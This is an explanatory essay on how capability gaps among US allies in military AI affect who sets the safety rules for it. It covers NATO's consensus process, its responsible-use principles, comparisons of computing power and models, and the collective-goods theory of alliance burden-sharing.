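# Capability gaps between allies and who sets the safety rules for military AI

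## What are safety rules for military AI, and how does an alliance make them?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, from searching satellite photographs to choosing what a weapon will strike. Few countries can build the most advanced systems. Most members of NATO, an alliance of 32 North American and European states, depend on American technology for them, as do most members of the separate alliances that the United States has with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States is therefore the leading ally, the member with by far the greatest military AI capability. Every other member is a smaller ally, including Britain and France.

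Allied governments have also written safety rules meant to keep military AI lawful, reliable and under human control. These rules take the form of principles, policies, tests, certification, operational limits and treaties. The capability gap may give the leading ally control over the rules and weaken promises that allies have already made. Smaller allies may resist American standards or rely on them to avoid the cost of developing their own. Readers need to know what the rules are and who can make or block them to judge these effects.

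### What military AI does

In intelligence analysis, software sorts through more material than people can read or watch. A typical program scans satellite images for tanks and marks the likely ones for an analyst to check. Targeting software uses such findings to suggest targets. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal long-term programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Planning software helps a staff decide which unit does what, and when. Ukraine's Delta system does some of this work for a force that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. It merges sensor reports into one picture and keeps the drones out of each other's way.

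The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles in this way. Bondar and Mande judge that, among attack drones, Russia's V2U comes closest to doing this, though they think no army has yet fielded a drone that selects and engages targets entirely on its own.

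The distinctions between these uses matter because the strictest rules apply to weapons. US policy on autonomy does not cover systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets can avoid the reviews that a drone must pass. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any software that selects targets and directs force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) asks only for tighter wording, because different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons".

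### Five kinds of rule

The loosest kind of safety rule is a statement of principle. The US State Department issued one in November 2023, a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023, also produce such statements. Governments, companies and researchers attend, and states may endorse a closing document that has no legal force. A government that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation, but no court can make it comply.

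National weapons policy is firmer. The American example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It bans no class of weapon, but most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive binds only the department's own personnel, and the executive branch can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the whole text updated within 90 days. Under laws listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify the congressional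 defence committees of changes to the directive and of any waiver.

Testing and certification rules require evidence that a system works. Under the same directive, American testers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and test it again when its software changes. Retesting is especially important for AI because a retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed. A test becomes binding on manufacturers when a defence ministry refuses to buy or field anything that has not passed it.

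Operational limits, such as the familiar rules of engagement, apply to people already in the field. For example, a commander might allow a drone to strike only vehicles, only inside a marked area and only until nightfall. Soldiers must obey these limits like any other order, and a commander with the right authority can loosen them overnight.

Treaties bind the states that ratify them under international law. The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has protocols that ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, and by March 2026 they had not agreed on any binding rule for these weapons. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, which the US government does not support. Even without a special treaty, the general law of war applies to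 attacks that use AI, so using software to choose the target does not make an unlawful strike lawful.

### How NATO decides

NATO decides by consensus, without voting. Governments consult until they have a text acceptable to all, at every level from the North Atlantic Council, the top political body, down through its committees (NATO, 2023). According to FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, members developed this practice because the founding treaty of 1949 gave them no voting procedure, and it survived when some US senators proposed abolishing it after the 2003 quarrel over Iraq.

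Unanimity would require each member to state a vote in favour (Congressional Research Service, 2003), whereas consensus requires only that no member blocks a decision. Officials often use a silence procedure, in which they circulate a draft with a deadline and the draft stands if no member objects in time. *To Protect the Pledge*, an essay in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, notes that this allows a government to acquiesce in something it would not have voted for.

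Formally, Luxembourg can block a NATO text on AI just as the United States can. But a veto applies only to texts, so it cannot stop an ally from building a system at home or make that ally share what it has built.

For technical rules, expert groups draft a standard, and governments then sign up to it through a standardisation agreement, or STANAG. Members agree to implement the standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation", according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022). There are hundreds of these agreements, on matters from air-to-air refuelling to ammunition sizes. One of them, STANAG 5524, records the members' agreement to use a common catalogue of NATO standards for connecting their systems (NATO 2023). The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the process as "basically voluntary", although states can sometimes agree to make a standard mandatory.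 However, NATO has used its standards to certify units for its Response Force, a multinational force that it kept at high readiness, so an army that ignored them could find its troops unfit to serve in that force.

The purpose of all this is interoperability, the ability of allied forces and systems to exchange data and operate together. A simple example is a fuel hose that fits another country's aircraft. Interoperability is harder to achieve with AI because AI programs depend on data, which allies store, label and classify differently. In CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan warn that commanders without shared data could end up basing decisions on old or irrelevant information.

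Allies' rules can also be incompatible. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared how US allies approach the ethics of defence AI and argued that forces which distrust the legal or ethical basis of each other's systems may be unable to communicate and operate together. Stanley-Lockman also warned that if one country sets stricter standards for the systems it will send on a joint operation, its partners may conclude that it is not taking an equal share of the risk to life. These are predictions rather than accounts of a coalition that broke down over AI, but they explain why an ally with few AI systems of its own has reason to care about other allies' rules.

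Governments keep control of their own forces, whatever the allies agree in Brussels. NATO owns little beyond its headquarters and some surveillance aircraft. Troops, ships and drones belong to the members, which assign them to a NATO commander for an operation and can withdraw them. A government can also attach a national caveat, a limit on what its forces may do in a joint operation. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the north of Afghanistan for much of the war. In principle, a government could also lend a unit on condition that no machine choose the unit's targets.

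### The six principles and the Review Board

In October 2021 NATO adopted its first AI strategy, which includes six Principles of Responsible Use. These closely follow five principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted the year before. In the strategy, NATO and its members commit to applying the six principles to the AI they develop or consider for deployment, at every stage of a system's life.

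- Lawfulness: allies will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law "as applicable". A targeting program exempts nobody from the duty to tell soldiers from civilians.
- Responsibility and accountability: allies will apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". An officer cannot blame the software.
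- Explainability and traceability: AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review methods, sources and procedures that others can check. Someone who asks why a program flagged a building should be able to find out.
- Reliability: each application will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and allies will test its safety, security and robustness within them for as long as it is in service. Success at spotting tanks in a desert does not clear a program for use in snow.
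- Governability: people must be able to interact appropriately with a system, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: allies will take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data, such as a tendency to misjudge people of one ethnic group.

NATO's six principles concern the care with which allies build, test and run whatever systems they choose to have. They contain no restraints, meaning rules that forbid a weapon or a use, beyond those existing law already imposes. Governability comes closest to a limit, but an ally can satisfy it with a working off switch without specifying how closely anyone must watch the system. NATO states that the principles do not supersede existing obligations and offers them as a baseline to members, some of which had their own principles. Reynolds and Atalan note that the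 alliance has no mechanism to enforce AI standards.

In October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to establish the Data and AI Review Board, which was meant to turn such general language into checks that an engineer could carry out. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. Work began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) aimed to finish by the end of that year. The board's founding document calls for a process standard, which covers how a team builds and manages a system but does not set a score the system must reach.

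In that document, NATO requires its own bodies to comply with the standard once the board issues it, while allies "may choose" to use the board's tools at home. NATO also instructs the board, which turns the principles into practice, not to raise unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption. When NATO revised its strategy in 2024, it kept all six principles and added plans for an alliance-wide network to test and evaluate AI, which members without their own laboratories could use.

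### Human judgment and human control

There are two competing phrases in the debate over autonomous weapons. The American one comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains human judgment as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon, which does not require manual control. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of desert, concludes that only enemy armour is moving there, and sends an autonomous drone to hunt tanks for an hour. That commander may well have exercised appropriate judgment,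 even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

Campaigners and many governments that want binding limits use the phrase "meaningful human control," which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. States have not agreed on a definition, but it usually means that a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge each attack, be able to step in, and answer for the result. On a strict reading, this rules out the tank hunt, because no person knows which vehicle the drone will hit or what will be beside it at that moment.

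The American phrase leaves the amount of human involvement to the government that owns the weapon, while campaigners intend theirs to set a minimum for everyone. There is a good case for flexibility when a ship is under missile attack and its crew has no time to approve each shot. The US government also argues that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. But a standard that adjusts to every context gives outsiders little basis for arguing that a government has gone too far. "Meaningful" is also somewhat flexible, since a government could say that careful design and testing, done months before a strike, amount to control.

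This difference could affect joint operations. Two allies could fly the same model of drone in the same operation and disagree about whether it may attack once the enemy has jammed its radio link, and the stricter ally might then refuse to supply the other with targets. NATO's principles do not resolve this disagreement. Their wording is closer to Washington's, with references to "appropriate" judgment and "appropriate human-machine interaction" but not to "meaningful human control". Endorsing all six principles does not commit an ally to having a person control each attack.

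## How large is the gap in military AI between allies?

A smaller ally's ability to keep stricter rules than Washington's depends partly on what military AI it can build and run without American help. No government publishes a full account of its military AI, so researchers must estimate the gap from civilian industry, public contracts and the few systems that armed forces describe openly. Civilian industry is a sensible place to start because armed forces now buy much of their AI from commercial companies.

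### Models, computing power and money

The most advanced AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates that draws heavily on customs records, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea share the remaining 18% with India, the Gulf states and the rest of the world. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of newly acquired computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputers, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they played only "marginal roles" in the large clusters of chips that AI requires.

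These shares are based on where chips are located, but a ministry in Berlin can rent computing power in Virginia over the internet. The shares therefore exaggerate the everyday difference in what allies can do, though not how much allies rely on American suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

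The gap in models is wider still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, includes a count of notable models, which Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. American institutions released 50 in 2025, Chinese institutions 30, South Korean institutions 5, and British and French institutions one each. The count does not weight models by capability, so South Korea's total does not mean it has a tenth of American capability. Totals also depend on the definition used. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market commentary that also uses Epoch's data, lists 104 American language models for the same year, 9 South Korean and 2 British. The United States is far ahead on both counts.

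Defence AI budgets would be the most direct measure, but ministries do not report them on a common basis, and much of the money is inside programmes for aircraft, ships and intelligence. The nearest substitute is total government spending on AI. According to Stanford HAI, the US government committed about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while European governments together committed about $3.7 billion in contracts, including $1.6 billion from Britain. Only the American figure includes grants, so the comparison somewhat overstates the American lead. European spending is also rising quickly. Germany made 40% of its commitments for the period in 2024 alone, and Britain made 28%.

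The table combines Stanford HAI's figures for models and contracts with MUFG's server numbers. The server numbers cover servers of every kind, including those that host online shops and newspapers, so they are the weakest evidence on AI. A dash means the source gives no figure, not that the figure is zero.

| Country | Notable AI models, 2025 | Installed servers, millions | Government AI contracts, 2013–2024 |
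|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 33.4 | $20.4 billion (with grants) |
| Britain | 1 | 2.7 | $1.6 billion |
| France | 1 | 1.6 | $320 million |
| Germany | – | 2.5 | $505 million |
| Japan | – | 2.2 | – |
| South Korea | 5 | – | – |
| Estonia | – | – | – |

Economic size explains part of the gap. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, and the United States has about twelve times as many servers and nearly thirteen times the contract value. Size explains much less of the fifty-to-one difference in models. France's economy is only slightly smaller than Britain's, yet its contract total is a fifth of Britain's, perhaps because the French state does more of the work in its own agencies. The surveys cover large economies, so Estonia's blank row is not evidence of how well its army uses the software it has.

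### Systems in service

Comparing the systems that armed forces use is harder, because most of the evidence comes from purchases that governments choose to announce. The clearest case is command software such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. NATO has also bought a Palantir system and installed it at command centres in the Netherlands and Belgium. The purchase took about six months, among the fastest in the alliance's history. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, saw "no real competitor" able to deliver something similar in time, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. He acknowledged European worries about dependence but said anyone offering an alternative would have to show that it worked and could arrive quickly.

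Poland followed on 27 November 2026 with a five-year Maven agreement worth about $300 million. Its defence minister promised that only the Polish armed forces would own the encryption keys, the servers and the information on them. That protects Polish secrets, but *W.A.R. on the Horizon* (2026), a weekly briefing on European security from Beyond the Horizon ISSG, warns that Poland will still rely on proprietary software, updates and specialist support. If Palantir stopped supplying updates, Poland would keep its data but need another program to analyse it.

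Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder of the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a think tank in Tallinn, reached a similar judgment about Europe as a whole. They describe the adoption of military AI as uneven across European NATO countries, and the United States as dominant in both military use and the AI industry. They argue that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, especially advanced models that can coordinate missile strikes with other actions, such as jamming or cyberattacks, across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. They also want Europe to build an entire AI industry of its own. Part of their reason is that American policy has moved away from principles the allies once shared.

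Governments also differ in how detailed their plans for military AI are. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for defence, a virtual proving ground for AI-enabled equipment, and agreements with cloud companies to keep services running in a national emergency. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* notes that the corresponding European Union documents contain no specific recommendations on defence AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since the EU's member states are responsible for defence and write their own plans, but that division of responsibility is also one reason why European adoption is uneven.

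### Capability, dependence and willingness

Allies can differ in military AI in three ways that are easy to confuse because they can look the same from outside. An ally may be able to do less with AI than the leading ally can. It may be dependent, meaning that what it can do relies on systems the leading ally supplies and could withhold. Or it may be unwilling to use AI for a given purpose, regardless of what it could build or buy. For example, an ally whose army has no target-selection software may be unable to build it, unable to obtain it or opposed to having it.

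Britain is ahead of France in these figures on servers and contracts and level with it on notable models, but it relies more on American suppliers for military AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence has made Palantir a strategic partner, while France's armed forces ministry commissioned a data-analysis platform called Artemis from the French companies Thales and Atos. Their nuclear forces differ in the same way, with British submarines carrying American-built Trident missiles while France builds its own.

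French officials and advisers have long treated independence as a goal in itself. The experts behind France's AI strategy wanted a data policy that would keep the country from becoming a "digital colony" of Chinese and American giants. *The Path of Least Resistance* (Konaev and Chahal, 2021) cites this position as a possible obstacle to transatlantic cooperation. But French independence is limited because AI chips come mostly from a supply chain that no ally controls. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia, an American company, accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Even the United States, the leading ally, depends on TSMC's factories.

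Poland is in a different position from France. It is clearly willing to use AI in command, and its purchase will increase both its capability and its dependence. This is probably the most common pattern among smaller allies that want advanced systems soon, because renting the leader's software is much faster than building a rival.

Unwillingness is harder to measure. In one cross-national survey, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea has more notable AI models than any other US ally in the table, so a shortage of engineers cannot explain its public's view. But governments do not always share their public's view. Konaev and Chahal note that the South Korean government joined the United States, Britain and France in opposing talks on a new treaty to ban such weapons in advance. The survey also covered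 only autonomous weapons, and someone who opposes those may accept software that sorts satellite photographs.

### "Haves" and "have-nots"

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg examines how uneven capability affects alliances. He divides allies into AI "haves" and "have-nots" according to their money, skilled people, defence bureaucracies and political support for the technology. Many of NATO's poorer members, for example, were spending their defence budgets on replacing Cold War equipment and had little left for AI.

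Lin-Greenberg allows that a division between allies with and without advanced AI could at first be harmless or even useful. Allies already specialise, and a state with strong AI could supply that while others supply infantry or ports. But if AI becomes necessary for fighting at all, allies without it could contribute less and those with it would have to do more. This would strain the alliance politically, as the states doing more complained that others were not doing their share. The alliance would also have fewer forces to send and might be unable to sustain a large war. Lin-Greenberg adds that AI shortens the time available for decisions, while allies need time to consult and compromise.

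Allies may differ in their willingness to use military AI as well as in their capability. South Korea and Germany together host more than 60,000 American troops, and in a future conflict either government might object to an ally using AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory. A smaller ally could therefore restrict the leading ally's use of AI even if it has little military AI of its own.

NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 is the precedent for such a gap between allies. The alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of the province. Accuracy mattered a great deal because there were civilians on the ground and 19 governments had to stay united, but few air forces could bomb accurately with any reliability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* (1999) attributed American dominance of the campaign to a "near-monopoly on precision weapons". According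 to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, the United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft and flew by far the most missions. Britain and France also delivered precision-guided weapons, and Germany and Italy helped to suppress Yugoslav air defences. But the European allies generally lacked the equipment to strike accurately by day and night and in bad weather.

The European allies lacked capability, but showed little sign of unwillingness. They committed roughly as large a share of their own aircraft as the Americans did and provided the airbases on which the campaign depended, but they could not take on many of the most important missions. In *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force*, Peters, Johnson and colleagues (2001) advised Europeans to reverse their defence cuts and to expect continued emphasis on the Defense Capabilities Initiative, a plan to make all NATO forces easier to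 deploy, supply and operate together. The United States had drafted the plan and NATO had adopted it, so the most capable ally also set the terms on which the others were to catch up.

Kosovo is an imperfect guide to AI. An air force that lacks precision bombs must buy them, adapt its aircraft and train its crews, which takes years. Software is easier to copy, and NATO obtained a working command system in about six months. Since 2020, the have-nots have therefore been able to buy what the leader already uses, an option that Lin-Greenberg's division does not emphasize. An ally that does so can join operations that would otherwise have excluded it, but it becomes dependent on a supplier and still needs people who understand the software well enough to notice its errors.

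### Who shares data with whom

Lin-Greenberg's second concern about joint operations was data. A program that recognises anti-aircraft missile sites must learn from many pictures of them, and it works better if allies pool theirs. Governments hesitate to share because a picture can reveal where a satellite or an agent was and how much it could see. A smaller ally may therefore end up with a poor program even if it has good engineers.

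Secrecy is one obstacle to sharing data between allies. Allies also store their data differently, and Konaev and Chahal point out that contractors sometimes treat data from sensors and weapons as their own property. They suggest methods such as federated learning, in which each country trains a shared model on its own raw data and passes on only what the model has learned. The Five Eyes group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already has procedures for exchanging sensitive data, which gives Britain an advantage that France, Germany, Japan and Estonia cannot gain by spending more.

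NATO has made progress with commercial data. On 17 November 2026, it launched a Global Data Marketplace with the US Space Force, which NATO (2026) expects to speed up purchases of commercial space data and services. Buying commercial images avoids some of the difficulty because they do not expose a government's own satellites.

But getting the data to every ally remains awkward. Developments Today's *NATO sees governance, not data supply, as the bottleneck* reports that Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told a conference in Colorado that outdated policies force members to rely on exceptions and workarounds even to share commercially produced information with each other. Vandier similarly complained in November 2026 that old security policies limit the sharing of classified information and so hold back NATO's use of AI. His remarks come second-hand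 from *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cites the European news service Rapporteur. Sputnik has an interest in making NATO look hampered, but Lynch's account makes the substance believable.

Sputnik also reports Lynch as saying in May that differences in how members regulate AI make it harder for them to combine map and satellite intelligence. If so, differing rules cause part of the practical gap between allies, and more computing power would not close that part.

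### Where a smaller force can lead

Ukraine is the strongest evidence against a single ranking of military AI capability with the United States ahead in every area. It is not allied with the United States, is far poorer than most NATO members and would come near the bottom of any list of data centres. Yet the European Defence Agency's *European Defence Matters* (2026) calls it "one of the world's most dynamic military innovators", and the EU's defence ministries are learning from it as the agency brings lessons from the Ukrainian battlefield into its own work.

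Cheap drones and constant fighting explain much of this. A small program that steers a drone towards a vehicle can run on a modest chip inside the drone, so it needs no large computing cluster once it is in use. It does need recent footage of real vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and in mud, which Ukraine's drone crews collect every day. Engineers can learn within days that a new Russian jammer has defeated their software and send out a corrected version. An army at peace, however rich, has to imitate these conditions on a test range. The footage is also valuable to Ukraine's partners, which gives Ukraine something to bargain with.

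Smaller allies at peace also have opportunities in military AI. Konaev and Chahal recommend starting with logistics, such as predicting which engine parts will fail, because the data are less sensitive and mistakes do less harm than in combat. They cite a NATO committee's view that small and medium-sized allies with good scientists and engineers "can play an outsized role" in AI. Free models also help, since many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download and run. Stanford HAI reports that one such model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. A defence ministry can run a downloaded model on its own machines, where the developer cannot switch it off. With most of the leading companies' models, the customer sends each request to the company's servers, and the company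 can refuse to answer.

These advantages are strongest in narrow tasks. The researchers at the International Centre for Defence and Security see coordinating a whole campaign as Europe's pressing need. That requires advanced models and data from many countries' forces at once, so drone footage from Donetsk would be of limited help.

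## What does the collective-goods theory of alliances predict?

An ally with little military AI could work harder to catch up or leave the work to the United States. Economists have studied the same choice about military spending since the 1960s. Their theory is the basis for most claims that smaller allies free-ride, or contribute less because others already provide the good.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) began with two American complaints about NATO: the United States and some other large members seemed to bear too much of the cost, and the alliance never raised the number of divisions its own members had called necessary. Some people attributed this to American virtue or European irresponsibility, but Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether each government was simply following its national interest. At first this seems unlikely, because the European members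 spent a smaller share of their income on defense than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves. The explanation depends on what kind of good an alliance produces.

### Why deterrence is a collective good

A loaf of bread is a private good because if one person eats it nobody else can, and the baker can refuse to give it to anyone who doesn't pay. A collective good lacks at least one of these features. Either it is impractical to exclude people who don't pay, or an extra user takes little or nothing away from the others, or both. A bridge on a quiet road lacks only the first feature, since it has room for every car but a toll gate can turn away drivers who don't pay.

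*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) explains that nuclear deterrence during the Cold War was neither rival nor excludable. Missiles on a submarine can deter an attack on eighteen allies as well as on fifteen, provided the enemy believes that retaliation would follow. Washington could not easily leave an ally out, because many American soldiers lived with their families in West Germany, Britain and Italy, and an attack on those countries would have killed Americans and drawn the United States in. France and Britain, which also had nuclear weapons, could not easily leave out their neighbours, because a war so close by would have damaged them too.

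Geography could have the same effect without nuclear weapons. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that once NATO had paid to defend Germany and France against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra. Belgium would therefore have had much the same protection whether it spent a lot or a little.

### Free defence as extra income

Suppose a government has an income of Y. It spends q on defence and x on everything else, so x + q = Y. Its allies spend S on defence, and because deterrence is collective, the government enjoys the total, Q = q + S. Adding S to both sides of the budget gives:

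x + Q = Y + S

The government is in the same position as a country with no allies and an income of Y + S. Olson and Zeckhauser made this point with a diagram, but added that a country cannot sell the defence its allies provide. If it would prefer a total amount of defence smaller than S, the best it can do is spend nothing on defence.

Governments with more income usually buy more of most things. But this extra income comes entirely as defence, so a government that wants to use some of it for schools or tax cuts has to reduce its own defence budget. In the theory, free-riding is just this adjustment and requires no bad faith.

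For example, suppose a government has an income of 100 and always wants defence to equal a tenth of its resources, counting its allies' defence spending as part of both. Alone, it spends 10. If its allies spend 5, its resources are 105 and it wants 10.5 of defence in total, so it spends only 5.5 itself. If its allies spend more than about 11, it spends nothing. These responses make up the government's reaction curve, q = 10 − 0.9S until q reaches zero, where q is its own spending and S is its allies' spending.

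An equilibrium is a point where the allies' reaction curves cross, so that no ally wants to change its spending given what the others spend. If two governments both have an income of 100 and the tastes just described, each spends about 5.3 on defence and benefits from the combined total of about 10.5. Each has slightly more defence than it had alone, for about half the price.

A small difference in income greatly changes each country's share of the cost. If one country has an income of 105, it spends 7.9 and the other spends 2.9, so a country that is 5% richer pays 73% of the cost. Once it is more than about 11% richer, the curves no longer cross, and it pays for everything and buys exactly as much as it would have bought alone.

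Olson and Zeckhauser explain why larger allies bear a disproportionate share of the defence burden with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income. Suppose Big Atlantis spends twice as much on defence, which looks fair. One more unit of defence costs both countries the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because twice as many people there benefit from it. At any total, Big Atlantis will want more defence or Little Atlantis will want less, so the proportional division cannot last.

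### Too little defence, unevenly paid for

The arithmetic is easier if the effect of income is left out, as Olson and Zeckhauser do in their simplest case. Each ally's choice then depends on its marginal benefit, the most it would pay for one more unit of defence when the alliance already has Q units. Suppose this is 8/Q for a large ally and 2/Q for a small one, and every unit costs 1.

On its own, each country buys until the next unit is worth only what it costs. The large country stops at 8 units, where the next unit's value, 8/Q, equals its cost of 1, and the small country stops at 2.

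Now the two form an alliance. If both kept their old forces, the total would be 10, and the last unit would be worth 0.8 to the large ally and 0.2 to the small one. A unit costs each of them 1, so both cut back. The large ally stops cutting when the total falls to 8. At that total, another unit is worth only 0.25 to the small ally, so it keeps cutting until it buys nothing and the large ally buys all 8.

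The small ally now has four times the defence it had alone, at no cost. The large ally has the same defence as before and still pays the full cost, though it gets only 80% of the benefit. The exploitation hypothesis is the prediction that larger allies will pay a larger share of the cost than their share of the benefit. Sandler and Murdoch illustrate it with an ally that spends $250 billion next to one that would like to spend $5 billion, and expect the small one to spend very little. The word "exploitation" overstates the theory, since the large ally is also doing what suits it best. Olson and Zeckhauser say explicitly that no moral conclusion follows from their model.

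The total is also too small. Both allies enjoy the same unit of defence, so its value to the alliance is the sum of its value to each, 8/Q + 2/Q, or 10/Q. That equals the cost of 1 when Q is 10. At 8 units, one more would bring benefits of 1.25 for a cost of 1, but neither ally has a reason to buy it. For any number of allies that contribute, the equilibrium has

MB₁ = MB₂ = … = MC

where MB is an ally's marginal benefit and MC the cost of one more unit. The best total for the alliance requires

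MB₁ + MB₂ + … = MC

The ideal total of 10 happens to equal the sum of what the two countries bought alone, but only because of the formulas in this example. "Ideal" here means only that no change could make one ally better off without making another worse off, judged by the allies' own preferences, so a reader who thinks those allies are already overarmed can still accept the derivation.

### How allies could pay for the missing units

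In the example, both allies would gain if they split the cost of the two missing units in proportion to their benefits. The large ally would pay 1.6 for benefits worth about 1.79, and the small ally would pay 0.4 for benefits worth about 0.45. Splitting the cost of all ten units this way would also produce a total of 10, but the small ally would then pay 2, mostly for defence that it already had free, so it would be better off refusing. An alliance is therefore much more likely to agree to share additional costs than to renegotiate how it shares the total cost.

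NATO has long shared some costs by percentage, including those of common pipelines and supply depots, and the theory predicts that this burden will be divided differently from that of the main forces. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended more percentage sharing. They also suggested that smaller members might form a union, which would be closer in size to a large ally and so have more reason to contribute.

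In a Lindahl scheme, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, everyone pays in proportion to benefit. Van Dam, in *Defence burden sharing in Europe*, applies this to the European members of NATO, using national income and closeness to Moscow to estimate how much each country values defence. The Baltic states and Finland should spend the largest shares of their income, and Portugal, Iceland and Spain should pay the least. Distance from Moscow is a rough guide to what a government fears, but asking governments directly would be worse, because each would save money by understating how much it cared. Van Dam recognises that finding honest preferences is the hard part of any Lindahl scheme.

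Other schemes that sound fair can lead allies to produce too much defence. *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1967) considers one such scheme, in which each ally pays the others for the value of the defence it receives from them. Each ally would be paid for the full benefit its forces brought to the others, and would also owe less as its own forces grew, because extra defence from the others would be worth less to it.

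The same paper argues that allies, left to themselves, produce too little defence and produce it in the wrong places. Allies differ in what they produce cheaply, so an efficient alliance might have the United States supply missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry. Lin-Greenberg's suggestion that some allies could specialise in AI follows the same logic. The two economists accept that a government may reasonably value self-sufficiency more than the savings from specialising.

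### When smaller allies pay more

These results depend on strong assumptions, which Renaud Bellais, a defence economist, lists in the Canadian Military Journal (2025). The theory assumes that the alliance produces one purely collective good, and that each country decides as if it were a single person, at the same time as the others. It also assumes that a unit of defence costs every ally the same and that one ally's forces are a perfect substitute for another's. Bellais considers these assumptions quite realistic for the 1960s and much less so today.

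Olson and Zeckhauser relaxed some of these assumptions themselves and found several cases in which smaller allies contribute more than the simple model predicts.

The most dramatic exception to disproportionate burden-sharing is all-out war. The government in the earlier example spent a tenth of any extra income on defence, but one fighting for survival might spend all of it, in which case defence is what the two economists call a "superior good". Help from allies then raises the total defence the government wants by the full amount of the help, so it has no reason to cut its own effort. Britain, in their example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American mobilisation steadily strengthened the Allied side. Burdens need not be disproportionate under these conditions, but total defence is still too small because each ally ignores the benefit of its spending to the others.

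The cost per soldier can also rise with the size of a force. Calling up the first few thousand soldiers costs less per soldier than calling up a large part of the population. A small country can therefore get a fair amount of conventional strength by spending the first few percent of its income. In the worked example, the small ally would start to contribute if its first units cost less than 0.25, their value to it once the large ally has bought 8.

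In the model, the larger ally is the one that values defence more in absolute terms. It need not be the richer one, since a country may value defence more because it borders the enemy. Consistent with this, Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, found that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO members bordering Russia or Ukraine increased their military spending more than comparable countries.

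The most important exception concerns benefits that a country gets only from its own forces. In the 1960s, Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and troops it raised for that war could also have added to NATO's strength. Economists now call collective and national benefits from the same spending "joint products".

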